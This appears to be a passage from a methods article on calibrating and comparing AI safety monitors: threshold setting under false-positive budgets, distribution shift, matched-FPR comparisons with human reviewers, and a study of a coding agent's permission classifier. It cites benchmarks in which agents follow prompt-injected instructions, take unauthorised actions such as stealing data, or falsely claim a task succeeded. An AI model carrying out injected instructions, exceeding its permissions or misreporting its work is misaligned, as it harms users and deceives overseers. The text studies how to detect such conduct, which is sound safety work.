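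### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a team needs harmless cases that it did not use to build the monitor. The team freezes the monitor and scores these cases. For a 5% budget, the obvious threshold is the score that 5% of them exceed.

That choice breaks the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried it on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them harmless. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. By chance, the harmless scores in a sample are too low about as often as they are too high, and when they are too low, so is the threshold. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

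Tong and colleagues instead choose a threshold that has at most a small chance, δ, of breaking the budget. The strictest threshold that a sample of m harmless cases can supply is its highest score. Let the true cut-off be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The sample's highest score is below this cut-off only if all m scores are, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. This must be no more than δ, so

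m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ at 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the minimum sizes are as follows.

| False-positive budget (α) | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To set a threshold that keeps to a false-positive budget, a team needs a number of benign cases equal to roughly 3 divided by the budget. It doesn't need any examples of attacks, but without them it won't know how many attacks the monitor will catch.

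These are bare minimums. With exactly 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and one strange or mislabelled case could push it so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. With more cases, the team can use the r-th highest score instead. The chance of breaking the budget is then at most the chance that fewer than r of the m cases score above the true cut-off:

Σ C(m, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to r − 1.

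For a 5% budget, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless cases, or at the twelfth-highest among 372. The first threshold has 1% of the harmless cases above it, and the second has 3% (11 cases). Having more harmless cases therefore allows a lower threshold, and usually a higher TPR, at the same level of confidence.

The formula assumes the cases are independent and come from the same source as the traffic the monitor will read. Three thousand actions from 30 sessions don't count as 3,000 independent cases if actions within a session resemble each other.

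The same calculation shows that a perfect score on a small test proves little. *Parallax* (2026), which presents a security system for AI agents, reports a 0% false positive rate because the system's default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. Even if those 50 were a random sample of normal work, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% at the same level of confidence. The test is large enough to reveal a serious problem, as it did for a stricter configuration that blocked 18 of the 50 actions.

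### A weaker guarantee, and scores that are too coarse

Bista and colleagues use a related method called conformal calibration. For each new case, they count how many of n harmless calibration cases score at least as high, and calculate

p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

The monitor flags a case if p is no more than α. On average over possible calibration sets, this flags at most a share α of harmless cases. Meeting a 1% budget this way takes only 99 harmless cases instead of 299, but the guarantee is weaker. With 99 cases, the threshold is again the highest harmless score, and there is a 37% chance that its true FPR is above 1%. A team that sets its threshold once and keeps it for a year has good reason to prefer the stricter method, which needs 299 cases.

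Bista and colleagues tested conformal calibration on public email datasets, with 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a false-positive budget of 1%. They compared it with choosing a threshold on a separate validation set. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, the validation-set threshold gave an FPR of 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced the FPR to 0.8%, but it also reduced the TPR from 93.8% to 87.5%.

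The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a fourfold overshoot. A more likely cause is that the model used only 11 different scores, so large groups of emails tied, and a threshold can only include or exclude a whole group. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of adjusting scores, made no difference because neither can separate emails with the same score.

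Coarse scores can also leave a monitor without a useful operating point inside the budget. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores. Conformal calibration chose a threshold that had an FPR of 0.1% and caught 56.4% of the bad emails. A looser threshold caught 88.7%, but its FPR was 1.5%. Much of the budget went unused because no available threshold came closer to the limit without exceeding it.

Averaging several runs of the model costs more money, but it gives finer scores, which let a monitor use more of its false-positive budget. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers, the number of different scores rose from 33 for a single run to 105. The TPR under conformal calibration rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed at about 0.5%. Pramod and colleagues also average several samples of a score from 1 to 10.

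### When the threshold does not carry over

All these guarantees apply only to harmless cases like those in the calibration set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harmless cases change. They studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The detectors mostly read the model's internal activations. They set thresholds for a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

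One detector, MTK, had an FPR of 11.6% to 27.2% on the real prompts, depending on the model it was protecting. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget. The main problem was that Dolly's tidy instructions scored lower than the prompts people really type. A sample of 200 is also small enough for some overshoot by chance, but MTK kept closer to the budget when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of real prompts.

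Setting the threshold on real prompts fixes this, but the detectors then catch fewer attacks, because much of their apparent skill came from the extra false alarms. For a simple probe on Llama-2, the average TPR across twelve kinds of attack fell from 95% to 71%, and for the same type of probe on Vicuna, it fell from 77% to 40%.

Small errors in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a monitor catches. On one kind of attack against Llama-2, MTK caught 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Someone who tested only the second threshold would think that the monitor reliably catches this kind of attack.

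A threshold set on real traffic from one source can also flag a different share of real traffic from another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds strict enough to flag only 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged just 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. For one monitor, the stricter threshold raised the number of harmful requests that got through from 162 to 270 out of 344.

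Bista and colleagues give a limit on how much such a change can raise the FPR. Let ε be the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic, which is the largest change in the share of any category of cases. If the FPR was at most α before the change, it is at most α + ε afterward. For example, suppose a new product feature generates 2% of the harmless sessions, the monitor flags all of them, and the other sessions are the same as before. An FPR of 1% would then rise to almost 3%, nearly tripling the reviewers' workload.

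A change to the monitor also invalidates the threshold, because an updated model may give the same case a different score. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, scoring a fresh set of legitimate cases with it, and calculating a new threshold before deployment. Between updates, an operator can track the overall flag rate. If it jumps, either the harmless traffic has changed or there are more bad cases, and someone will have to read a sample of the flagged cases to find out which.

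Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set classifier thresholds on WildChat, a public dataset, during development. They then measured the final system's flag rate on Anthropic's production traffic while the classifier ran in the background without blocking anything. This is a good way to check whether a threshold carries over to live traffic before false positives affect users.

### Gao's test of four settings

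Gao applied this kind of calibration to monitors in four settings. In each one, Gao compared a probe that reads a model's activations, a monitor that uses only visible information such as text, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The monitors had to predict different things:

- In Models Under Pressure, whether a message describes a high-stakes situation.
- In LASR, whether Llama-3.2-3B is about to refuse a request. (A refusal isn't misbehaviour, but the statistics work the same way.)
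- In AgentDojo, whether an agent that has just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output will carry it out.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail at its task.

Gao set thresholds to keep the false-positive rate (FPR) within budgets of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and required a true-positive rate (TPR) of at least 80% at both. None of the monitors met that requirement. The table shows the joint monitors' FPR and TPR on test data at each threshold.

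| Setting | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR / TPR | 10% budget: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for a 10% budget, which requires 29, or a 5% budget, which requires 59. Gao therefore set no threshold. The monitor raised no alarms, and Gao rightly did not report this as an FPR of zero. A shortage of harmless cases may also explain part of the result for Models Under Pressure. With only 69 cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score, and the joint monitor used 0.7 points of its 5-point budget. More harmless cases might have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR.

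The problem on LASR was poor separation, as too many positive cases scored no higher than the top few percent of harmless ones. LASR had plenty of harmless cases, and its thresholds kept to their budgets. Gao also tried the probe with an ordinary 5% threshold, which made no allowance for chance variation. The TPR was still only 75%, so more calibration cases wouldn't have been enough. The ordinary threshold came closer at the 10% budget, with a TPR of 81%, but its FPR was over budget at 11.4%.

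The most extreme result came from a secondary AgentDojo probe, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gao ran each case ten times. The AUROC describes single attempts, while the threshold was set to limit false alarms across all ten. On whole cases, the main probe had an AUROC of only 0.80. Still, no unsafe attempt crossed the secondary probe's threshold, so its TPR was zero both by attempt and by case.

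AgentDojo's 100 harmless calibration cases were enough to set a threshold for the 10% budget, but on the test cases the three main monitors had false-positive rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. The probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases. Gao calculated that a result at least this bad had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, so the two sets almost certainly differed in some way that mattered. The monitor without access to activations also exceeded the budget, so the problem wasn't specific to probes.

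An average FPR can also hide where false alarms are concentrated. At the 5% budget, the monitor without activations raised false alarms on 2.7% of AgentDojo's harmless cases overall, but on 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. A team that worked mainly in Slack would have exceeded the budget from the start.

Adding an activation probe can still raise the TPR at a fixed false-positive budget. At the 5% budget, it raised the TPR from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% in LASR. In one exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to do well at FPRs below 10% instead of across the whole curve. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, and its FPR fell too. A similar attempt for the 5% budget cut the TPR from 72% to 57%.

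Gao acknowledges several limits to the study. The analyses of Models Under Pressure and LASR were done after earlier results on those benchmarks were known, and about a fifth of LASR's test requests also appeared in its training data. Excluding those requests lowered the joint monitor's TPR by about one percentage point at each budget. AgentDojo had 38 positive test cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and covered only one type of attack. Both agent settings used probes on one layer of one small model. Treating ten attempts as one case suits a system that retries its tasks, but is of little use for judging a system that runs each task once.

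Four settings that differ this much can't show how often monitors fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim that they do. The project set the 80% requirement itself. Gao also didn't measure how much reviewer time a false alarm takes or how much work it blocks, so the 5% and 10% budgets are illustrations. For the company with 100,000 sessions a day, even a 5% budget would allow about 5,000 false alarms a day.

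## Why monitors must be compared at the same false-positive budget

People usually want to know how good a monitor is because they are choosing between it and something else, such as a rival monitor, a keyword list or the person who does the job now. Comparing catch rates seems the obvious way to choose, but it only works if both sides have the same false-positive budget. The argument runs as follows:

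1. Anyone whose monitor gives scores can lower its threshold and get a higher TPR by accepting more false alarms.
2. False alarms are costly, so a higher TPR obtained this way has a price.
3. When two monitors have different TPRs at different FPRs, the difference may therefore come only from their thresholds.

A vendor could sell the monitor from the ten-transcript example as two products, one with a threshold of 85 and the other with a threshold of 58, and truthfully advertise that the second catches twice as much as the first.

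Suppose an engineer reviews an agent's actions, catching 60% of the bad ones and flagging 5% of the harmless ones, which is a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. A vendor advertises a monitor that catches 80%, but measured that figure at an FPR of 15%. At an FPR of 5%, the monitor catches only 55%. In 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad, the engineer would catch 60 bad actions and flag 495 harmless ones. The monitor would catch 80 and flag 1,485 at the vendor's FPR, or catch 55 and flag 495 at the engineer's.

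| | Catches | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 | 40 | 495 |
| Monitor as advertised | 80 | 20 | 1,485 |
| Monitor at the engineer's FPR | 55 | 45 | 495 |

The advertised lead of 20 points becomes a deficit of five once both raise the same number of false alarms.

This doesn't show that the engineer would also win at an FPR of 15%, because nobody has tested the engineer there. The engineer could reach a TPR of at least about 64% by keeping the existing flags and adding others at random until the FPR reached 15%. Choosing the extra flags carefully would presumably raise the TPR further, but only a test could show whether it would reach 80%.

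Matching is unnecessary when one side has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR. That side is better whatever the errors cost.

### Comparing a person with a curve

A person who answers yes or no has only one operating point, as does a keyword list, so the simplest way to compare a monitor with either is to match its false-positive rate to theirs. Testers give both the same cases, calculate the false-positive rate of the person or keyword list, set the monitor's threshold to produce the same rate, and compare the two true-positive rates.

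*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with a commercial AI system at the same false-positive rate (FPR), using 249,402 breast X-rays from a Danish screening programme. (Medical papers call the true-positive rate sensitivity, and one minus the FPR specificity.) The radiologists who read the images first caught 63.5% of 2,033 cancers at an FPR of 2.3%. With its threshold set to the same FPR, the AI system caught 62.6%.

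A difference like this needs an interval, and the interval should use the fact that both sides read the same cases. Suppose there are n bad cases, of which b were caught only by the person and c only by the monitor. Cases that both caught or both missed don't affect the difference, which is

d = (b − c) / n.

*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* discusses several ways to build an interval from such disagreements. The simplest 95% interval is

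d ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

In Kühl and colleagues' study, the AI and the radiologists who read first disagreed on about 23% of the cancers, or roughly 468. The radiologists alone caught about 243 of these and the AI alone caught about 225, a difference of 18. The AI's true-positive rate was therefore 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 3.0 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Treating the AI and the radiologists as if they had read different women's images would have widened the interval by almost half. The disagreements also show that readers with equal catch rates can catch different cancers. Acting on a flag from either the AI or the radiologists would have caught about 75% of the cancers, though with more false alarms than either raised alone.

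Tests of AI monitors are much smaller. If the engineer and the monitor both review the same 200 bad actions, the engineer might catch 30 that the monitor misses, and the monitor might catch 20 that the engineer misses. The engineer is five percentage points ahead, but the confidence interval runs from two points behind to twelve ahead. With 1,000 bad actions and the same proportions, it would run from about two points ahead to eight. The simple formula also becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing two yes-or-no tests on the same people, bases its advice on the sample size and base rate because both affect how often the standard methods give wrong results.

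The formula treats the matched FPR as exact, but testers have to estimate it too. If the engineer flags 25 of 500 harmless actions, the true FPR could easily be 3% or 7%. Between FPRs of 5% and 15%, the monitor's TPR rises by an average of 2.5 points for each point of FPR. An error of two points in the engineer's FPR could therefore shift the monitor's TPR by about five points, as much as the difference between their TPRs.

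A bootstrap can include this uncertainty. The testers draw a new sample from their cases, with repeats allowed, recalculate the person's FPR, reset the monitor's threshold and record the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The statistics package *pROC* uses 2,000 bootstrap samples by default when it compares the areas under two curves.

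Testers can also match the TPRs and compare false alarms. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* made both comparisons for one AI system. At the first readers' specificity, the AI's TPR was 5.1 points lower than theirs. At the readers' TPR, the AI recalled 3,369 more women for further tests, an increase of 48.3%. Both figures describe the same shortfall, but the second sounds much worse, so it helps to publish both.

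If neither side gives scores, testers can still match their FPRs by discarding some of one side's flags at random. For example, discarding half of the engineer's flags would leave a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 2.5%. This is crude because the engineer, if asked to flag less, would probably keep the more convincing flags, but it gives a minimum for the TPR the engineer could reach at that FPR.

### Several reviewers

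Most tests involve several people, and averaging their results can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers are equally skilled but differ in how readily they flag a case. One catches 40% of bad cases at an FPR of 1%, and the other catches 76% at an FPR of 25%. Together they average 58% at an FPR of 13%. But operating curves usually bend upwards, so the average of two points on a curve falls below it. If both reviewers are on the curve TPR = FPR^0.2, either could catch about 66% at an FPR of 13%. A monitor that caught 62% at that FPR would beat the "average reviewer" but be worse than both reviewers at telling good cases from bad.

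Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, found this problem in several well-known medical AI studies. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used such averages. They propose using a method from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies, to fit a summary curve through the reviewers' points. The method accounts for the tendency of reviewers who catch more to also raise more false alarms.

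In one study, an AI system for skin cancer appeared to outperform the average of 22 dermatologists, but only four of the 22 did worse than that average point. The area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI. These figures are rough because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off published graphs by eye, and the area includes false-positive rates at which no dermatologist worked. Still, they show that averaging was enough to change whether the AI or the dermatologists seemed better.

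The number of reviewers also affects the uncertainty. A study of pneumonia on chest X-rays used four radiologists and reported that its AI was significantly better than their average. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer allowed for differences between radiologists, the area under the radiologists' summary curve was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The AI's area was 0.77, which is inside that interval.

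The simple average is useful if a company assigns cases to its two reviewers at random. The team will then catch 58% of bad cases at an FPR of 13%, and the monitor that catches 62% would be an improvement. But that improvement wouldn't be evidence that the monitor is more skilled than the reviewers. Asking both reviewers to apply the same standard might improve the results even more.

### Two tests against simple rules

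Comparing an expensive monitor with a static baseline, such as a list of suspicious text patterns, shows whether the monitor is worth its cost. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge (a language model instructed to assess an agent's actions) with three other monitors. The comparison used 108 transcripts in which a coding agent did something unauthorised, such as stealing data, and 108 matched transcripts in which it did the same task properly. Language models generated the transcripts from a catalogue of security incidents.

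| Monitor | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| 847 text-pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rules first, with unclear steps sent to the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| 23 kinds of policy constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% |

The judge has the highest TPR and the lowest FPR, so it dominates the other monitors without any need to match FPRs. The pattern rules add very little over random flagging, since flagging 77.8% of transcripts at random would catch 77.8% of the bad ones. A reader who saw only the TPRs might mistake the rules for a cheap substitute for the judge, because their recall is only nine points lower and they cost nothing per query.

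Even that small margin overstates how well the rules perform. Felicia and colleagues counted a bad transcript as caught if the monitor flagged any step, including steps before the agent had done anything wrong. On average, the rules first flagged a bad transcript five steps before the violation. These early flags are false alarms that happened to occur in bad transcripts. Only 23% of the rules' catches, or about 20% of all bad transcripts, came within three steps after the violation began. For the judge, the equivalent figure is about 85%.

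Felicia and colleagues calculated a precision of about 0.60 for the judge, assuming that 8.1% of transcripts are bad. If only 0.1% are bad, the same TPR and FPR give a precision of 1.7%. In 100,000 transcripts, the judge would catch about 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise nearly 5,600 false alarms. The FPR estimate comes from about six false alarms in 108 clean transcripts, so the true rate could be between about 3% and 12%.

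Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to watching agents in real time, but they tested only one large collection of rules, apparently without adjusting it to a false-positive budget. Removing the noisiest rules might have produced a much better operating point. A fair comparison would give the baseline the same tuning as the monitor it is compared with.

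Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that a simple classifier outperformed language-model judges at detecting false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, a customer-service agent might confirm a refund that it never issued. Advani trained the classifier on the words and word pairs in transcripts from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and compared it with five judges. When the classifier and the judges each flagged the 10% of cases they scored as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Across flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, Advani reports that the classifier caught four to eight times as many.

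When reviewers can read only a fixed number of alarms, it is sensible to compare monitors that flag the same share of cases, provided both monitors have the same mix of good and bad cases. Advani's figures show that the classifier and the judge did not. The base rate, or share of cases that are bad, equals precision times the flag rate, divided by the TPR. At the 10% flag rate, precision was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, which implies that about 7% of the classifier's cases were bad and about 45% of the judge's. With 45% bad cases, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all cases could catch only 22% of the bad ones.

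The published figures are enough to work out each side's FPR, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

| Share flagged | Classifier: TPR / FPR | Best judge: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% / 1.5% | 6% / 4% |
| 10% | 72% / 5% | 13% / 8% |
| 20% | 89% / 15% | 25% / 16% |

The classifier has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the judge in every row, so Advani's conclusion holds. If we draw straight lines between the judge's points, the classifier catches about eight times as much as the judge at an FPR of 5% and four times as much at 15%. The published ratio is therefore about right, although the comparison behind it was flawed.

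The comparison was also uneven because the classifier had learned from labelled transcripts of the same kind, while the judges had no examples. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC fell from at least 0.82 to between 0.66 and 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result supports trying a simple trained classifier wherever labelled cases exist, but it doesn't show that word-count classifiers beat language models in general.

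A fair comparison tests both monitors on the same question as well as at the same false-positive budget. A second experiment in the same paper used different questions. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge had 0.54. Every test case was a failed task, and the aim was to separate agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure, but Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5, so the judges' low scores are weaker evidence about their ability than they appear.

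### How breast screening trials report both errors

Breast screening is a useful precedent because it has a low base rate, misses that can do serious harm, and a long history of counting false alarms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, an AI system assigned each image to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the TPR was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The FPR was 1.5% in both groups, so the TPRs can be compared without adjusting a threshold.

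The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (82 and 93 cases, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). This showed that AI support was not substantially worse on this measure, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Most of the gain in TPR came from the extra cancers found at screening. Without AI, some of these might have stayed undetected until after the two-year follow-up, and similar cancers would then be missing from the other group's total. Even so, readers can judge far more from the trial than from a count of cancers found. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would perform alone.

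*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson et al., 2026) compared Google's AI with the first readers of 115,973 British mammograms. The AI had a higher TPR (54.1% against 43.7%) but also a higher FPR (5.7% against 4.8%). Both TPRs are low partly because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months later. The difference in thresholds probably explains only part of the TPR gap. Flagging more mammograms at random until the readers' FPR reached 5.7% would have raised their TPR by about half a percentage point, though well-chosen flags would have raised it more.

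The study's statistical test allowed the AI's specificity to be up to five percentage points below the readers'. Since the readers' false-positive rate was 4.8%, an AI that raised nearly twice as many false alarms could have passed. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that specificity can hide differences that a false-positive rate would reveal. They also suggest, based on an analysis done after the main results, that matching the readers' specificity could have reduced false alarms while keeping detection competitive.

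The team then ran the system at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. Using a threshold set on older images, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks, the team had to choose a stricter threshold. A match on old data therefore needs to be checked on new cases, as does a false-positive budget.

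Matching false-positive rates can also favour the machine. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 1,258 British readers on a set of difficult cases. At the developer's recommended threshold, the AI caught 88.7% of cancers and the average reader caught 87.5%, so they looked about equal. But the AI's false-positive rate was about 13%, while the readers' was about 21%. At the readers' false-positive rate, the AI caught 92.1% of cancers, a lead of 4.6 points that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI's maker funded the research but had no part in producing it, and the "average reader" was a pooled figure, which tends to understate people's skill.

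### When the two sides have different costs

One objection to matching false-positive rates is that the monitor may never run at the matched rate. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a monitor can choose the monitor's threshold. People who approve commands all day may flag almost nothing, and a monitor set to match their false-positive rate would flag almost nothing either. The relevant comparison for the replacement decision is between the reviewers as they actually work and the monitor at the threshold the company would use. The company then has to decide whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms.

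That calculation needs the cost of each error. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. With a base rate of π, the average cost per case is

π × c_FN × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, use this formula, with the costs rescaled to add up to one, to work out what common measures assume. On a graph of TPR against FPR, all the points with the same average cost lie on a straight line with the slope

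(1 − π) × c_FP / (π × c_FN).

A move up and to the right lowers the average cost only if it is steeper than the equal-cost line. Moving from the engineer's operating point to the advertised monitor's raises TPR by 20 points and FPR by 10, a slope of 2. At a base rate of 1%, the equal-cost line has a slope of 99 × c_FP / c_FN, so the move lowers the average cost only if c_FN is more than about 50 times c_FP. This matches the ratio of the counts, since the advertised monitor avoids 20 misses but raises 990 more false alarms, about 50 for each miss avoided.

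A related measure, net benefit, converts false alarms into an equivalent number of catches and subtracts them from the actual catches. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the engineer's 60 catches and 495 false alarms give a net benefit of 60 − 495 / 20, or about 35 catches. The table shows the net benefit of each option per 10,000 actions.

| A miss costs as much as | Engineer | Monitor at 15% FPR | Monitor at 5% FPR |
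|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 35 | 6 | 30 |
| 50 false alarms | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 100 false alarms | 55 | 65 | 50 |

The base rate can matter as much as the relative harm of misses and false alarms. In StepShield, Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini as the judge. It caught 88% of bad transcripts at an FPR of 0.9%, while GPT-4.1-mini caught 95% at 5.6%, so neither was better on both measures. They preferred GPT-4.1-mini as the best trade-off between recall and cost. If 8.1% of transcripts are bad, GPT-4.1-mini's extra catches are worth the extra false alarms as long as a miss does at least seven or eight times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 0.1% are bad, a miss has to do more than 600 times as much harm.

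The monitor's false alarms may also be more or less disruptive than the engineer's. Suppose the monitor's only make an agent retry, while the engineer's hold up a colleague and are three times as disruptive. An FPR of 15% for the monitor then causes the same disruption as 5% for the engineer. At those rates the monitor catches 80% and the engineer 60%, so the advertised comparison is fair.

Measures that leave out how bad each kind of error is still weight the errors implicitly. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. In the 10,000 actions above, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, while the engineer would be just under 95% accurate. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy made up more than half of the measures used for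 yes-or-no classifiers.

For a monitor whose scores are correct probabilities, AUROC amounts to averaging the harm from errors over many assumptions about how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm. The monitor's own scores determine how much weight each assumption gets. AUROC can therefore weigh two monitors' errors differently in the same test, even though a missed attack does the same damage whichever monitor missed it.

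Flores and colleagues also distinguish decisions that compete for a fixed number of places from those that don't. A team that can read 100 alarms a day should compare monitors by what each catches in its top 100 alarms. A monitor that blocks commands automatically has no such limit and can judge each command separately, so its threshold should depend on the harm done by blocking a safe command and by allowing a dangerous one.

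People rarely know the relative costs of false alarms and missed attacks, such as how many interrupted tasks are as bad as one successful data theft. Even in criminal justice, where the question is centuries old, Flores and colleagues cite answers ranging from 5 to 100 for how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. They recommend averaging the results over a plausible range of cost ratios. Their method needs scores that are accurate probabilities, which many monitors don't provide, but anyone can calculate net benefit at several ratios from the TPR and FPR. The exact ratio doesn't matter if one monitor has the highest net benefit at every plausible ratio. Otherwise, the people who will bear the consequences have to decide.

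A fixed false-positive budget implies a judgment about how many false alarms a catch is worth, even though nobody has to state it. A company that holds the advertised monitor to an FPR of 5% rather than 15% gives up 25 catches to avoid 990 false alarms. If it chose this deliberately, it considers a catch worth less than about 40 false alarms.

### Choosing the budget after seeing the results

Comparing monitors at the same false-positive budget doesn't prevent a tester from choosing a budget that favours one monitor. If the two curves cross, each monitor does better at some budgets, and a tester who has seen both curves can choose which one comes out ahead. Even if the curves don't cross, the size of the gap can vary widely. Advani's classifier caught about eight times as much as the judge at one false-positive rate and about four times as much at another, and a tester could accurately report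 either figure.

Testers should choose the budget before the test and base it on something unrelated to the result, such as the number of alarms that reviewers can read in a day. When a monitor is compared with a person, the person's own FPR sets the budget, so testers have less choice. They have more choice with a group of reviewers, because they could match the monitor to the strictest reviewer or the most lenient. They should therefore say in advance which reviewers they will use and how they will combine their judgments.

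Testers who can't know their readers' budgets can publish the whole curve, mark each person and fixed rule on it, and give the paired difference at several false-positive rates. If they add a budget after seeing the results, they should label it exploratory and check it on new cases.

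## A test case: an AI classifier against people approving commands

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the permission classifier described earlier makes those decisions. Newer versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless configured otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic justified making auto mode the default partly with a test that compared the classifier with people doing the same job. The test gives TPRs for both on the same commands, but no FPRs.

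### One dangerous command each

For the study in its August 2026 post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands.

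| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' TPR was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89.0%. The paired interval for the difference is about 73 to 78 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

That interval treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases. The post doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a handful, the 116 misses could all come from one or two commands that the classifier regularly allows, and the 89% would be a less reliable estimate for other commands than the sample size suggests. This problem affects the testers' rate less because 1,053 different people made those decisions.

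The classifier caught most of the commands that people caught, and many more. If a block by either a tester or the classifier were enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation, though part of the fall may have occurred because testers who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even at the start of a session, the testers did far worse than the classifier.

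### Reconstructing the false-positive rates

The study measured only half of each operating point, so a classifier that blocked 89% of everything would have got the same score. The post doesn't report the share of harmless prompts that testers refused or the share that the classifier would have blocked. The same study could have measured both, because the sessions contained plenty of harmless prompts, more than 50 in the longer ones.

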